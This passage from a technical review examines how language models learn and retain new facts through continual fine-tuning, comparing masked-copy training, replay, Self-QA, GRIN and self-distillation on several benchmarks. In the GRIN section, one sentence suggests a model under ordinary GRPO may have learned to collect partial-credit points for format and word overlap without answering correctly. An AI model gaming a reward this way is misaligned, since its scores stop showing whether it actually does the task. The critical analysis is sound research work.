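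Multiple choice avoids the threshold. In *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, Choi (2026) tested models on 4,739 changes to Wikidata over 24 months by comparing the log-probability of the right answer with those of wrong answers to the same relation. Choi divided each log-probability by the answer's length so that long names were not at a disadvantage. To check for damage to older knowledge, the test also included unchanged facts that never appeared in training. But multiple choice tests recognition, which models tend to retain longer than the ability to produce an answer.

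Choi also found that which method scored higher could depend on the test date. One method trained again on all past facts every month, and the other every six months. The monthly method led by 4.9 points in month 23 but trailed by 13.1 points in month 24, just after the other method's update. A final cumulative score on the Relational Cycle Benchmark could mislead in the same way if a method's accuracy rises and falls during the stream, which is a good reason to report the scores from every test.

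### Streams of single facts

Earlier benchmarks mostly treated each update as a separate fact. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, trained T5, a model with 737 million weights, on 221,779 recent news articles. They then tested it with fill-in-the-blank sentences about three kinds of fact: 17,474 about things that do not change, such as Dante's birthplace, 924 about things that had changed, and 797 about things that were new. Their main measure compares losses with gains:

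$$\text{FUAR} = \frac{\text{points lost on unchanging facts}}{\text{points gained on changed facts} + \text{points gained on new facts}}$$

Plain training lost 11.3 points on the unchanging facts and gained 8.6 on the changed ones, for a ratio of 1.08. The best method froze the part of T5 that reads the input and trained a small new part alongside it, which lowered the ratio to 0.28. The ratio compares percentages from test sets of very different sizes, so Jang and colleagues are not quite right to interpret a ratio of 1 as one old fact lost for each fact gained.

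Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Knowledge Learning for Language Models*, came closer to a strict stream. They turned Wikidata facts from 2019 to 2023 into short template sentences and trained a smaller T5 on them in a single pass. On a version of the stream with no repeated facts, plain training raised exact-match accuracy from 0.3% to 15.1%. They measured forgetting as the average change in accuracy on earlier material from one step to the next. On the four invented facts above, this measure would show no loss even though the model forgot fact 1, because it does not track individual facts. The forgetting score in the Relational Cycle Benchmark counts that loss.

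A model that memorised every fact separately and inferred nothing could get full marks on both of these benchmarks. The Relational Cycle Benchmark holds out some relations and is meant to detect such a model, but an earlier stream also tested inference. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) collected 506,035 questions and answers from five months of changes to Wikidata and divided them into eight batches. Its two-hop questions combine pairs of updated facts. For example, the podcast takes its name from the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod, so a model should be able to name the maker of the product that podcasts are named after. The model trains on the two facts as separate questions, so it can't rely on having seen them in the same paragraph. But only about 3.9% of the updates could be combined in this way, and many models would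 already know who makes the iPod.

Newer benchmarks address some of the remaining gaps. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) describes BLANK, which covers knowledge new to the model, and COUNTER, which covers knowledge that contradicts what it has already learned. Both give separate scores for recalling one fact, retrieving facts from several sources and reasoning from them. COUNTER also measures how often the model returns to its old answer. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) introduces OAKS, which tracks individual facts through repeated changes. The Relational Cycle Benchmark has no such changes, so a model never has to replace a conclusion because a premise is out of date.

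## Does training for relational structure cost factual retention?

Training for relational structure probably doesn't reduce factual retention in general. The evidence that it does comes mainly from one comparison on the Relational Cycle Benchmark. A 1.5-billion-weight model that also trained on text with the names hidden did better on unstated relations, but slightly worse on stated facts, than the same model with instance replay. When the results cover three orders of the stream instead of one, the model trained with hidden names does better on stated facts. Hiding names did not lower accuracy on stated facts compared with plain fine-tuning in any of the three models tested.

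### A fact and its masked copy

Rahmati and colleagues call their method Abstraction-Augmented Training. It pairs each paragraph with a copy in which placeholders replace the names. "Sarah is John's mother. Sarah is Jane's mother." becomes something like "A is B's mother. A is C's mother." The model then takes five training steps on each batch:

1. In the first step, it computes one loss on the original paragraph and another on the masked copy, and updates its weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two.
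2. In the other four steps, it trains on the original paragraph alone.
3. It moves on to the next batch and keeps neither version.

The loss in the first step is

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{masked}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{fact}}$$

where each L is the negative log-probability of the text and α, normally 0.5, is the weight on the masked copy. The original paragraph gets half the usual weight in one step and full weight in four, or 4.5 units out of 5. The method therefore takes away only a tenth of the direct training on the facts.

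The names change from one paragraph to the next, but each of the benchmark's 51 patterns recurs about 25 times. The masked copies of a pattern differ almost only in wording, so training on a new copy also rehearses the earlier ones, which don't need to be stored.

However, the paragraphs about a mother and two children never state the sibling link being tested, and neither do their masked copies. The copies give the model extra practice with the stated relations, but it cannot learn from them that the two children are siblings. It has to know already that children of the same mother are siblings, or learn this from another pattern that states sibling links. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, some people in each group had both a city and a language.

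### Why hiding names might reduce interference

Rahmati and colleagues explain the method by splitting the gradient, the direction in which an example pushes the weights, into a structural part g_r and an entity part g_e. The masked copy has no names, so they assume that it contributes only the structural part. The combined gradient in the first step is then

$$\alpha\, g_r + (1-\alpha)(g_r + g_e) = g_r + (1-\alpha)\, g_e$$

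and its variance from one example to the next is proportional to

$$\sigma_r^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 \sigma_e^2$$

Suppose the structural variance is 1 and the entity variance is 9. Without masking, the total variance is 10. Masking with α = 0.5 reduces it to 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25, so successive examples pull the weights in less varied directions. This reduction applies only to the first of the five steps, so if the two variances stay the same throughout, the average total over all five is 8.65.

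The assumption that the structural and entity parts change separate sets of weights is unrealistic, because a transformer uses many of the same weights to process names and relations. If the weights were separate, learning about new people could never disturb what the model knew about relations, so masking would have no such interference to prevent. With shared weights, the two parts can also be correlated, which adds a term that the formula omits.

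Lower variance also has a drawback. The model learns who John's mother is from the entity part of the gradient, and masking halves that part in the first step along with the noise.

Rahmati and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by measuring the loss at points along two perpendicular lines through the space of possible weights. Masked training lowered the variance of the loss by 17% and raised its average by 2.64%. This is only indirect support, because a smoother loss along two lines does not show that gradients vary less between batches.

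### Results on three models

Rahmati and colleagues compared masked training with plain fine-tuning and instance replay. Their replay method stores 100 paragraphs, sampled uniformly from all earlier ones. Once the store is full, the model trains on a sample from it in the first of the five steps on each new batch. The table shows cumulative accuracy.

| Model | Method | Unknown edges | Known edges | All edges |
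|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain fine-tuning | 40.3% | 53.3% | 49.2% |
| | Replay | 38.4% | 55.2% | 49.9% |
| | Masked training | 40.9% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Plain fine-tuning | 38.3% | 55.5% | 50.0% |
| | Replay | 38.0% | 57.2% | 51.1% |
| | Masked training | 38.8% | 55.5% | 50.2% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | Plain fine-tuning | 55.7% | 71.0% | 66.2% |
| | Replay | 63.7% | 71.5% | 69.1% |
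| | Masked training | 65.6% | 72.0% | 70.0% |

In the smallest Qwen model, masked training scored 2.5 points higher than replay on unknown edges and 0.6 points lower on known ones. Rahmati and colleagues describe this as a characteristic trade-off, in which favouring shared structure slightly weakens memory for individual facts.

Compared with plain fine-tuning, masked training did not trade recall for inference. It got about 7 more of the 1,245 unknown edges right and about 33 more of the 2,730 known edges, so its larger gain was on the facts it was expected to recall less well. Most of its lead over replay on unknown edges arose because replay scored 2.0 points below plain fine-tuning there. This run is therefore better evidence that replay hurts inference than that masking hurts recall.

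The pattern is similar in Qwen2.5-3B, but replay has a larger advantage on known edges and scores highest overall. In SmolLM-1.7B, masked training scores highest on both kinds of edge, so there is no trade-off.

SmolLM also had by far the largest gains on unknown edges, with 9.9 points from masked training and 8.1 from replay. Replay only repeats earlier paragraphs, with no special emphasis on structure, so the two methods probably helped largely for the same reason, by making training more stable. Learning abstract patterns may explain some of the remaining 1.9 points.

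Any trade-off in retention on this benchmark would also be small, because the models forgot so little. In the smallest Qwen model, the forgetting score on known edges was 7.7% for plain fine-tuning, 6.4% for replay and 6.8% for masked training. In SmolLM, it was below 2% for all three. The Qwen models usually got a known edge wrong because they never reached the threshold for a right answer, and only occasionally because they reached it and then fell below it.

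### The order of the stream matters more than the method

Rahmati and colleagues also trained the smallest Qwen model on the stream in three different orders. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation.

| Method | Unknown edges | Known edges | All edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.8% ± 3.9 | 52.3% ± 1.2 | 46.7% ± 2.0 |
| Replay | 36.5% ± 1.9 | 53.7% ± 1.6 | 48.3% ± 1.7 |
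| Masked training | 37.5% ± 2.7 | 54.7% ± 0.7 | 49.3% ± 0.7 |

Masked training now leads replay by 1.0 point on both kinds of edge, so the trade-off has disappeared, but neither lead is reliable. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points on unknown edges and 1 point on known edges. All the methods used the same three orders, so comparing them within each order could be more precise, but this can't be done from the averages.

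The three orders appear to include the one in the main results. If so, the averages for the other two follow by subtraction:

| Method | Unknown edges, main order | Unknown edges, other two | Known edges, main order | Known edges, other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 40.3% | 32.1% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| Replay | 38.4% | 35.5% | 55.2% | 53.0% |
| Masked training | 40.9% | 35.7% | 54.5% | 54.9% |

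In the other two orders, replay beat plain fine-tuning by 3.4 points on unknown edges, but it lost by 2.0 in the main order. Masked training and replay were almost level on unknown edges, and masked training was 1.9 points ahead on known ones. This is roughly the opposite of the reported trade-off. Plain fine-tuning also happened to do better in the main order, scoring about 8 points higher on unknown edges than in the other two.

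The replay experiments show other signs of noise. With one training step per batch, the model scored 39.3% on unknown edges with a store of 50 paragraphs and 34.5% with a store of 100. It is hard to see why a larger store would lower the score that much. With five steps per batch, both store sizes gave the same score on known edges.

Masked training's most reliable advantage is its 2.5-point lead over plain fine-tuning on known edges (standard error about 1). Three runs are too few to be confident even of this lead, but it suggests that masked training does not reduce recall.

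Rahmati and colleagues also report that masked training makes a model less sensitive to the order of the stream. This fits the results for known edges, where masked training has the smallest standard deviation, but on unknown edges replay has the smallest.

### Changing how much the model trains on structure

Varying the emphasis on structure (α) within one method is a more informative test for a trade-off than comparing masking with replay, because those methods differ in several respects. If recall and inference compete, raising α should increase accuracy on unknown edges and reduce it on known edges.

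Rahmati and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and found no such pattern. Below 0.5, masking helped substantially on unknown edges and only a little on known ones. Both scores peaked at 0.5 and fell at higher values. Even at 0.9, the original paragraphs get 4.1 of the 5 units of weight, so too little training on the facts probably doesn't fully explain the decline. They suggest that the model overfits to the masked copies because so many are nearly identical.

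They also varied the number of training steps per batch from one to five. Extra steps on the original paragraphs raised accuracy on both known edges and unstated relations, apart from a small dip at four steps. The gain was larger on known edges.

Another experiment changed the content of the copies. One version replaced the names with category labels such as "city" or "person", and another was the shuffled control described earlier.

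| Copy used in the first step | Unknown edges | Known edges | Forgetting of known edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 40.3% | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Shuffled masked sentences | 39.0% | 47.6% | 11.6% |
| Category labels | 40.6% | 54.0% | 7.1% |
| Placeholders | 40.9% | 54.5% | 6.8% |

Rahmati and colleagues take the ranking of these results as support for structure-mapping theory, the psychologist Dedre Gentner's account of analogy. According to the theory, people draw analogies by matching relations and ignoring surface features, so removing more surface detail should help more. But category labels and placeholders differ by only 0.3 points on unknown edges and 0.5 on known ones, less than the variation between orders.

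Shuffling does much more harm, at least on known edges. Shuffled copies contain no names and take up the same share of the first step as coherent ones, yet they lowered recall of facts about named entities by 5.7 points compared with no copies. This suggests that recalling a fact depends partly on how well the model handles the relation involved. Recall and relational structure would then tend to get better or worse together, as they did when α changed.

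### Stories with a shared proverb

On the Narrative Abstraction Benchmark, the abstract version of a story is the proverb that the story illustrates. For this benchmark, Rahmati and colleagues lowered α to 0.15 and took one training step per batch.

| Method | New stories | Trained stories | Forgetting, new | Forgetting, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.9% | 86.7% | 14.6% | 5.7% |
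| Replay | 59.7% | 89.4% | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| Abstraction-Augmented Training | 61.4% | 86.8% | 14.3% | 5.6% |

Abstraction-Augmented Training scores slightly higher than plain fine-tuning on both new and trained stories, so it again shows no harm to memory. Its lead on new stories is 0.6 points, or about four of the roughly 625 new stories in the test set. That is smaller than the sampling error on a single score, which is about 2 points.

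Replay's 2.7-point lead on trained stories is more convincing, because there are about 5,600 of them. On new stories, Replay trails Abstraction-Augmented Training by 1.8 points, or about 11 stories. Rahmati and colleagues infer from Replay's higher forgetting score on new stories that revisiting old examples interferes with generalisation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few stories and one run. Replay also has the highest forgetting score on trained stories, where it is the most accurate method, so a higher forgetting score need not mean lower accuracy.

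### When does storing more make generalisation worse?

These experiments provide little evidence of a trade-off, but theory predicts one under some conditions. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that more transfer from the hippocampus to the neocortex can make the neocortex worse at predicting new experiences. Earlier versions of complementary learning systems theory assumed that more transfer was always beneficial.

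Their model has three parts. A "teacher" stands for the environment and produces an output from each input by a fixed rule plus random noise. A "notebook", standing for the hippocampus, stores each example immediately and replays it. A "student", standing for the neocortex, gradually adjusts its weights to reproduce the replayed examples. With no noise in the teacher, more replay improves both the student's memory and its predictions. With some noise, the student's predictions improve at first and then deteriorate because it starts to fit the noise. When noise dominates, even a little replay can make the predictions worse.

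*A simplified version with one noisy measurement per weight shows why.* Let S be the variance of the true weights and N the variance of the noise. The student starts at zero and moves a fraction s of the way to each measured value. Its average squared error about the true weights is

$$E(s) = (1-s)^2 S + s^2 N, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad s^{*} = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

Perfect memory of the measurements requires s = 1. The table uses three signal-to-noise ratios from the simulations and sets S + N to 1.

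| Signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) | Best s | Error at best s | Error with perfect memory | Error with no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

With no noise, perfect memory and perfect generalisation occur together. Perfect memory raises the generalisation error by a quarter at a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, and about twentyfold at a ratio of 0.05.

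Sun, Advani and colleagues therefore propose that the brain stops transferring a memory to the neocortex when further transfer would harm generalisation. The hippocampus keeps the unpredictable parts, so no part of the memory is lost. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* describes a similar division, in which a generative network learns the general pattern of events and the hippocampus supplies details the network cannot predict.

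In this theory, a memory is harmful if it is unpredictable, regardless of how detailed it is. Sun, Advani and colleagues point out that a fact can be arbitrary and still reliable. Nothing about the word "Paris" explains why it is the capital of France, but the fact always holds, so they treat it as having no noise. Most facts in the Relational Cycle Benchmark are also arbitrary but reliable. The theory gives no reason to expect that storing "Sarah is John's mother" more firmly would make a model worse at inferring siblings.

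A model that fits every exception closely could be worse at the benchmark's probable inferences about new cases, such as predicting where people work from where they trained. Separate scores for the edges that can't be derived from others would therefore be useful here too.

The theory has other limits as an account of language models. Most of its simulations use a linear student with 100 weights. Overfitting was worst when the number of examples equalled the number of adjustable weights, but a language model has far more weights than a small stream has facts. Sun, Advani and colleagues also note that some machine-learning methods can fit all their training data and still generalise well.

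### Room for both a rule and its exceptions

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, work out when a single model can both learn a rule and memorise facts that don't follow it. Most of their training examples follow a simple rule, and a fraction ε have random labels that the model has to memorise. Nothing in the data marks which examples have random labels. A linear model cannot do well at both tasks, because storing random labels distorts the rule it learns.

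A model with many more features can. Farné and colleagues describe a set of fixed features by two strengths: μ₁ for the linear part, which can follow the rule, and μ⋆ for the non-linear part, which can store exceptions. For one standard training method, kernel ridge regression, a model memorises every exception and also learns the rule as well as any model of this type can if

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

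The right-hand side is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 1.45 when 20% are. If the ratio is below the right-hand side, the model has to give up some recall to learn the rule as well as possible, and if it is above, the model stores every exception but learns the rule less well. The trade-off depends on whether the features suit the mixture of rules and exceptions, much as in Cheng and Lippl's theory of rankings.

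Networks that learn their own features may be able to generalise without losing facts. Farné and colleagues trained image classifiers on 6,144 pictures, in which the cats and dogs had true labels and the 1,228 cars had random ones. When the features were random, the final layer that best classified new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. When a four-layer network learned the features, the best final layer for new cats and dogs also reproduced every car label. The researchers do not know how training produced these features, or whether the network's depth was the reason.

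Limited capacity can create a more direct conflict. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models with 6 million weights on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated. A model first trained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per weight, a model had little room left, and every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. This trade-off is between old and new knowledge, but a full model would presumably also have to trade storing facts against storing relational structure.

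However, spare capacity does not guarantee that a model will learn the rule. In the arithmetic experiments in *Too Big to Think* (2025), smaller models could not memorise the examples but learned a rule that extended to new cases, while larger models memorised the examples and relied on pattern matching. A model with enough capacity for both facts and structure can avoid a trade-off, but its training still has to reward learning the structure.

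Wu and colleagues found that more thorough memorisation helped models generalise, and O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples helped models both use new facts and keep earlier ones. These findings are also hard to reconcile with a general conflict between recall and inference. The apparent drop in retention from masked training is best explained as noise from using a single order of the stream. Replay's advantage on trained stories is probably real, but it comes from seeing those stories again, and plain fine-tuning lacks it too.

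A real trade-off on the Relational Cycle Benchmark is most likely when model capacity is limited. A few thousand facts need little space, but Marek and colleagues note that developers often train small models on far more text per weight than is efficient, to make them cheaper to run. A 1.5-billion-weight model may therefore have less spare room than its size suggests. Comparing it with the 3-billion-weight Qwen model cannot settle this, because in both models the differences between methods are about as small as those between orders.

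## Which changes to training data or method improve both recall and inference?

Some changes to training improve recall and inference more than masked copies did. Training on varied questions and answers helps with both. GRIN, which combines supervised training with reinforcement learning, greatly improved inference while recalling single facts about as well as the best supervised method. However, most of these experiments tested only one round of training, so it is unclear whether the gains would last through a stream of new facts.

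### Questions teach more than articles

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, with training sets of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. In one experiment, they trained Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 passes on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather events that took place in 2024, after the model's original training data ended. The model then answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly. A typical question was about the heat index in a Philippine town on a particular day.

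Fine-tuning on conversations taught the same model a tone of voice almost perfectly, so Zhao and colleagues investigated why the articles were so much harder to learn from. It made little difference whether the facts were about the real world or about a character the model was meant to play, but the format mattered a great deal. Question-and-answer pairs were among the most effective formats and Wikipedia-style articles among the least. Models also retained numbers less well than categories. Even when they could state a fact directly, they used it poorly in multi-step reasoning, and training on similar reasoning examples did not fix this.

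In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same 126 facts about events in 2024, presented as four different tasks. They then asked reworded direct questions and broader questions that required applying a fact. They report that models averaged 48% accuracy on direct questions after training on questions and 17% after training on translation. The table instead averages the five models for which they list both scores, which raises the 48% to 53%.

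| Training task | Direct questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about the fact | 53% | 24% |
| Fill in a missing part of the fact | 34% | 15% |
| Convert the fact to structured data (JSON) | 20% | 16% |
| Translate the fact from French to English | 16% | 12% |

These scores measure recall rather than retention, the term Jan and colleagues use, because the models were not trained further between learning the facts and being tested. Larger models did better. After training on questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 38% of direct questions correctly, compared with 72% for one with 72 billion.

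They attribute the differences to how deeply each task makes the model process the content. A simpler explanation is that translation and conversion put the whole fact in the prompt. The model can write a good response by copying from the prompt, so it can learn these tasks without storing the fact in its weights.

### An answer in the prompt can block learning

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found direct evidence for such an effect. They invented 75 news items and wrote five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one of its questions is to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights answered the questions well when the item was in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it.

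To close this gap, Park and colleagues had the models write their own training text. The best method, Self-QA, has three steps:

1. The model reads the news item and writes questions about it.
2. In a separate conversation, it answers each question with the item in its prompt.
3. It trains on the questions and answers, without the item.

In mathematics and coding, larger models trained this way did nearly as well as with the item in the prompt. The gains were smaller for discoveries, records and political events. Training on paraphrases of the item helped much less.

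When the researchers put the news item at the start of each training conversation, models of every size lost nearly all of the benefit. They call this contextual shadowing. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 without the item and 0.95 with it. The error that training can reduce, the negative log-probability, is then 4.6 without the item and only 0.05 with it. Shadowing could also help explain why models learn so little from articles, which often state a fact early and then rely on it.

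Self-QA puts some of the inference into the training data instead of leaving it all for the test, as Lampinen and colleagues' expanded documents did. The models generated 1,024 conversations for each news item, and some of them probably resembled the test questions. The mathematics questions are stronger evidence of inference from stored facts, because a model can apply the definition of addiplication to numbers it has not practised on.

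### How many versions of an article does a model need?

In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) tested how much rewriting helps when there is very little text. They trained Llama-2-7B on 117 news articles, with up to 40 generated versions of each, and asked it 468 questions about them. Training on the original articles alone gave modest gains. Accuracy rose steadily as they added versions, and using four different rewriting prompts worked better than using one paraphrasing prompt.

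The best mixture included questions and answers, and it performed almost as well as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds a relevant article and puts it in the prompt. Without the questions and answers, the mixture performed more like a weaker retrieval system that supplied short extracts. Some of the benefit of the questions and answers may come from similar wording, because GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and many of the training ones. Llama-2's own paraphrases were as useful as GPT-4o's, so the method does not require a stronger model.

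The extra training that more versions require can also damage general ability. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose after a little training, then tended to fall as the amount of text grew. Retrieval lowered these scores more than most training methods did, but only because Abonizio and colleagues put retrieved news in front of unrelated questions. A practical system could retrieve articles only when they are relevant.

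### Active forgetting and indirect text

In an earlier paper, *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tried to make models store facts in a more usable form. They argued that plain statements mostly teach a model which words appear together. They trained models on 20 invented pairs of facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. Afterwards, the models assigned "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

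The researchers undid the training one layer at a time and found that direct recall depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third. They suspected that word association reduced the training error so quickly that the model had little left to learn from. As a remedy, they used active forgetting, in which they train the model, restore the upper two-thirds of its layers to their original weights, and train it again on the same text.

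They also tried text that never states the fact directly. For example, one passage assigns colours to London, Paris and Rome, then gives the colour of the capital of France. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on the invented facts.

| Training | Direct questions | Multiple choice | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Plain statements with active forgetting | 100% | 71.3% | 51.2% |
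| Indirect text | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

Active forgetting improved inference without reducing recall, but it helped less on more realistic data. It raised accuracy from 30.9% to 33.0% on questions that combined facts from Wikipedia articles. Feng and colleagues later found that a fact needed for the second step of an inference has to be in the late layers. Active forgetting resets those layers, although the second round of training can change them again.

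Indirect text was much more effective. To predict the colour of France's capital, the model has to recall Paris without reading its name after "the capital of France", and then find the colour of Paris in the passage. A two-hop question also requires the model to produce a name internally and use it. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, the model practised this only on pairs of facts whose two-hop questions were in the training data. Still, 20 pairs are very few, and the tests put five solved examples in the prompt. On MQuAKE-T, a set of real updates to Wikipedia, indirect text raised multi-step accuracy from 61.3% to 74.6%, but single-fact accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.8%.

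### Why reinforcement learning needs to be given the answer

Supervised training, the usual kind of fine-tuning, raises the probability of an answer supplied in the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model names John's mother correctly once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will include a right answer only 0.8% of the time.

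GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Leaving out a rescaling step, the comparison is

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$$

where R is the reward and A, the advantage, determines how strongly training favours or discourages the answer. If all eight answers score zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

GRIN, the method introduced in *From Memorization to Absorption*, adds the correct answer to the group as a ninth member. Suppose that right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and the model gets k of its own eight answers right. Then

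$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{8-k}{9}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{k+1}{9}$$

The supplied answer has an advantage of 0.89 when all of the model's own answers are wrong, 0.44 when half are right, and zero when all are right. Training therefore starts out much like supervised training and relies more on the model's own answers as they improve.

Earlier methods also added outside answers, but they multiplied the push towards each one by

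$$\frac{\text{probability under the model being trained}}{\text{probability under the source of the answer}}$$

The ratio of the model's probability for the next word to the source's probability is tiny when the model doesn't know the fact. If the model gives the word a probability of 0.001 and the source gives it 0.5, the training update towards that word is 500 times weaker than it would be without the ratio. GRIN leaves the ratio out for supplied answers.

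Reinforcement learning is the last of GRIN's three stages. First, the model turns each sentence of the new documents into simple questions and answers and trains on them. It then reads whole documents and writes more varied questions, many of which involve several sentences, with answers that give the relevant facts before the conclusion. The reinforcement learning uses this second set of questions and answers.

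### Results on BLANK and COUNTER

The researchers tested GRIN on Qwen3-4B. BLANK contains 776 documents, some about topics of which this model had no knowledge and others newer than its training data. In one example, a marine biologist was born in 1962 and became director of an institute in 2008. An inference question is how old he was when he became director (46).

For COUNTER, Qwen3-4B wrote an encyclopaedia entry on each subject from memory. A Gemini model then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. The resulting 252 documents contradict Qwen3-4B's original entries, whether or not those entries were accurate.

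The table shows accuracy on BLANK. Self-Tuning is an existing supervised method in which the model generates varied training tasks from the documents.

| Method | Single fact | Several facts | Inference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Self-Tuning | 54.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 24.3% |
| GRIN with supervised training in the last stage | 27.6% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
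| GRIN with ordinary GRPO in the last stage | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| GRIN | 52.5% | 21.2% | 31.7% | 35.1% |
| Retrieval | 69.5% | 11.3% | 39.3% | 40.0% |
| Document in the prompt | 76.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% | 49.3% |

GRIN answered more than four times as many inference questions correctly as Self-Tuning and scored only 2 points lower on single facts. The percentages suggest that GRIN got 58 of about 183 inference questions right and Self-Tuning got 13, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The same model with the document in its prompt got nine more right than GRIN, but that difference could be due to chance.

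Longer training does not seem to explain GRIN's lead. On COUNTER, the supervised methods stopped improving after about 15 passes, even when trained for 50. Some of the lead over Self-Tuning could come from practice in writing out the relevant facts, since models combine stored facts much better when they can write the intermediate steps. But the version with supervised training in the last stage used the same questions and answers and scored only 9.3% on inference.

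With ordinary GRPO, the model's score on single facts fell below its score before any training. A lack of reward would explain why the model learned nothing in the last stage, but not why its score fell. The program also gave partial credit for the format of an answer and for words shared with the correct one, so the model may have learned to earn those points instead of answering correctly.

On COUNTER, GRIN averaged 43.7%, compared with 24.6% for Self-Tuning, 38.6% for retrieval and 57.5% with the document in the prompt. But in 24% of questions about single facts, at least one of GRIN's five answers gave the old fact, compared with 9% for retrieval. With Llama 3.2 3B, GRIN's lead over Self-Tuning fell from 19 points to 3.

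All these results come from one round of injection, and the researchers did not test whether GRIN keeps earlier facts through later rounds or preserves general ability. Their training strongly penalised changes to the model's output probabilities, which might help with both. O'Neill and colleagues' results with a similar penalty suggest that the penalty could also make new facts harder to learn.

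### Self-distillation

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of the context distillation that O'Neill and colleagues tested. The teacher is the model itself with an example of the desired behaviour in its prompt. The student writes responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on them.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that self-distillation gives better performance on new tasks and much less forgetting than supervised training, for both skills and knowledge. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at earlier ones, but this is a different test from learning a stream of individual facts. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) discusses ways self-distillation can fail in models that reason at length before answering.

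The measure of difference between student and teacher can determine whether the student learns an unfamiliar fact. *In an invented example*, the teacher gives "Sarah" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. Forward KL divergence weights the differences by the teacher's probabilities, whereas reverse KL weights them by the student's. If all other answers count as one alternative, the push towards "Sarah" (the gradient on its score before conversion to a probability) is

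$$\text{forward: } 0.9 - 0.001 \approx 0.9, \qquad \text{reverse: } 0.001\left(\ln\frac{0.9}{0.001} + 2.29\right) \approx 0.009$$

where 2.29 is the reverse divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Reverse KL therefore pushes about 100 times less strongly, for much the same reason that the ratio in earlier reinforcement methods weakens the push towards an unknown answer.

### Learning facts on an earlier version of the model

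Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, found this difference in practice when they used self-distillation to teach a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model 1,125 invented facts. The model learned much more with forward than with reverse KL. Even with forward KL, it learned less than with supervised training, which taught the facts almost perfectly but damaged the model's earlier ability in mathematics. Self-distillation with forward KL preserved almost all of that ability.

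Their own method, grafting, trains an earlier version of the model on the facts and adds the resulting change in weights to the finished model:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{finished}} + \lambda\, M(W_{\text{earlier, trained}} - W_{\text{earlier}})$$

The number λ scales the change, and M removes the parts most likely to disturb existing abilities.

Wu and colleagues give a reason for training the earlier version. In their two-part linear model, if a fraction ε of the new material passes through weights that support an old skill, those weights change ε/(1 − ε) times as much as the rest. This ratio is 0.25 if ε is 20%, but about 0.05 if ε is 5%. They argue that ε is larger in a finished model because its later training makes it treat more inputs as examples of the skills it was trained on.

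With one setting that removed only 0.1% of the directions of change, the model correctly answered 99.5% of reworded questions about the new facts, and its score in mathematics contests was at least as high as before training. These results are impressive for recall and general ability, but none of the questions required inference from the facts. The researchers also taught all the facts together, so they did not test whether the model retains early facts after learning later ones.

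### Generating the weights with another network

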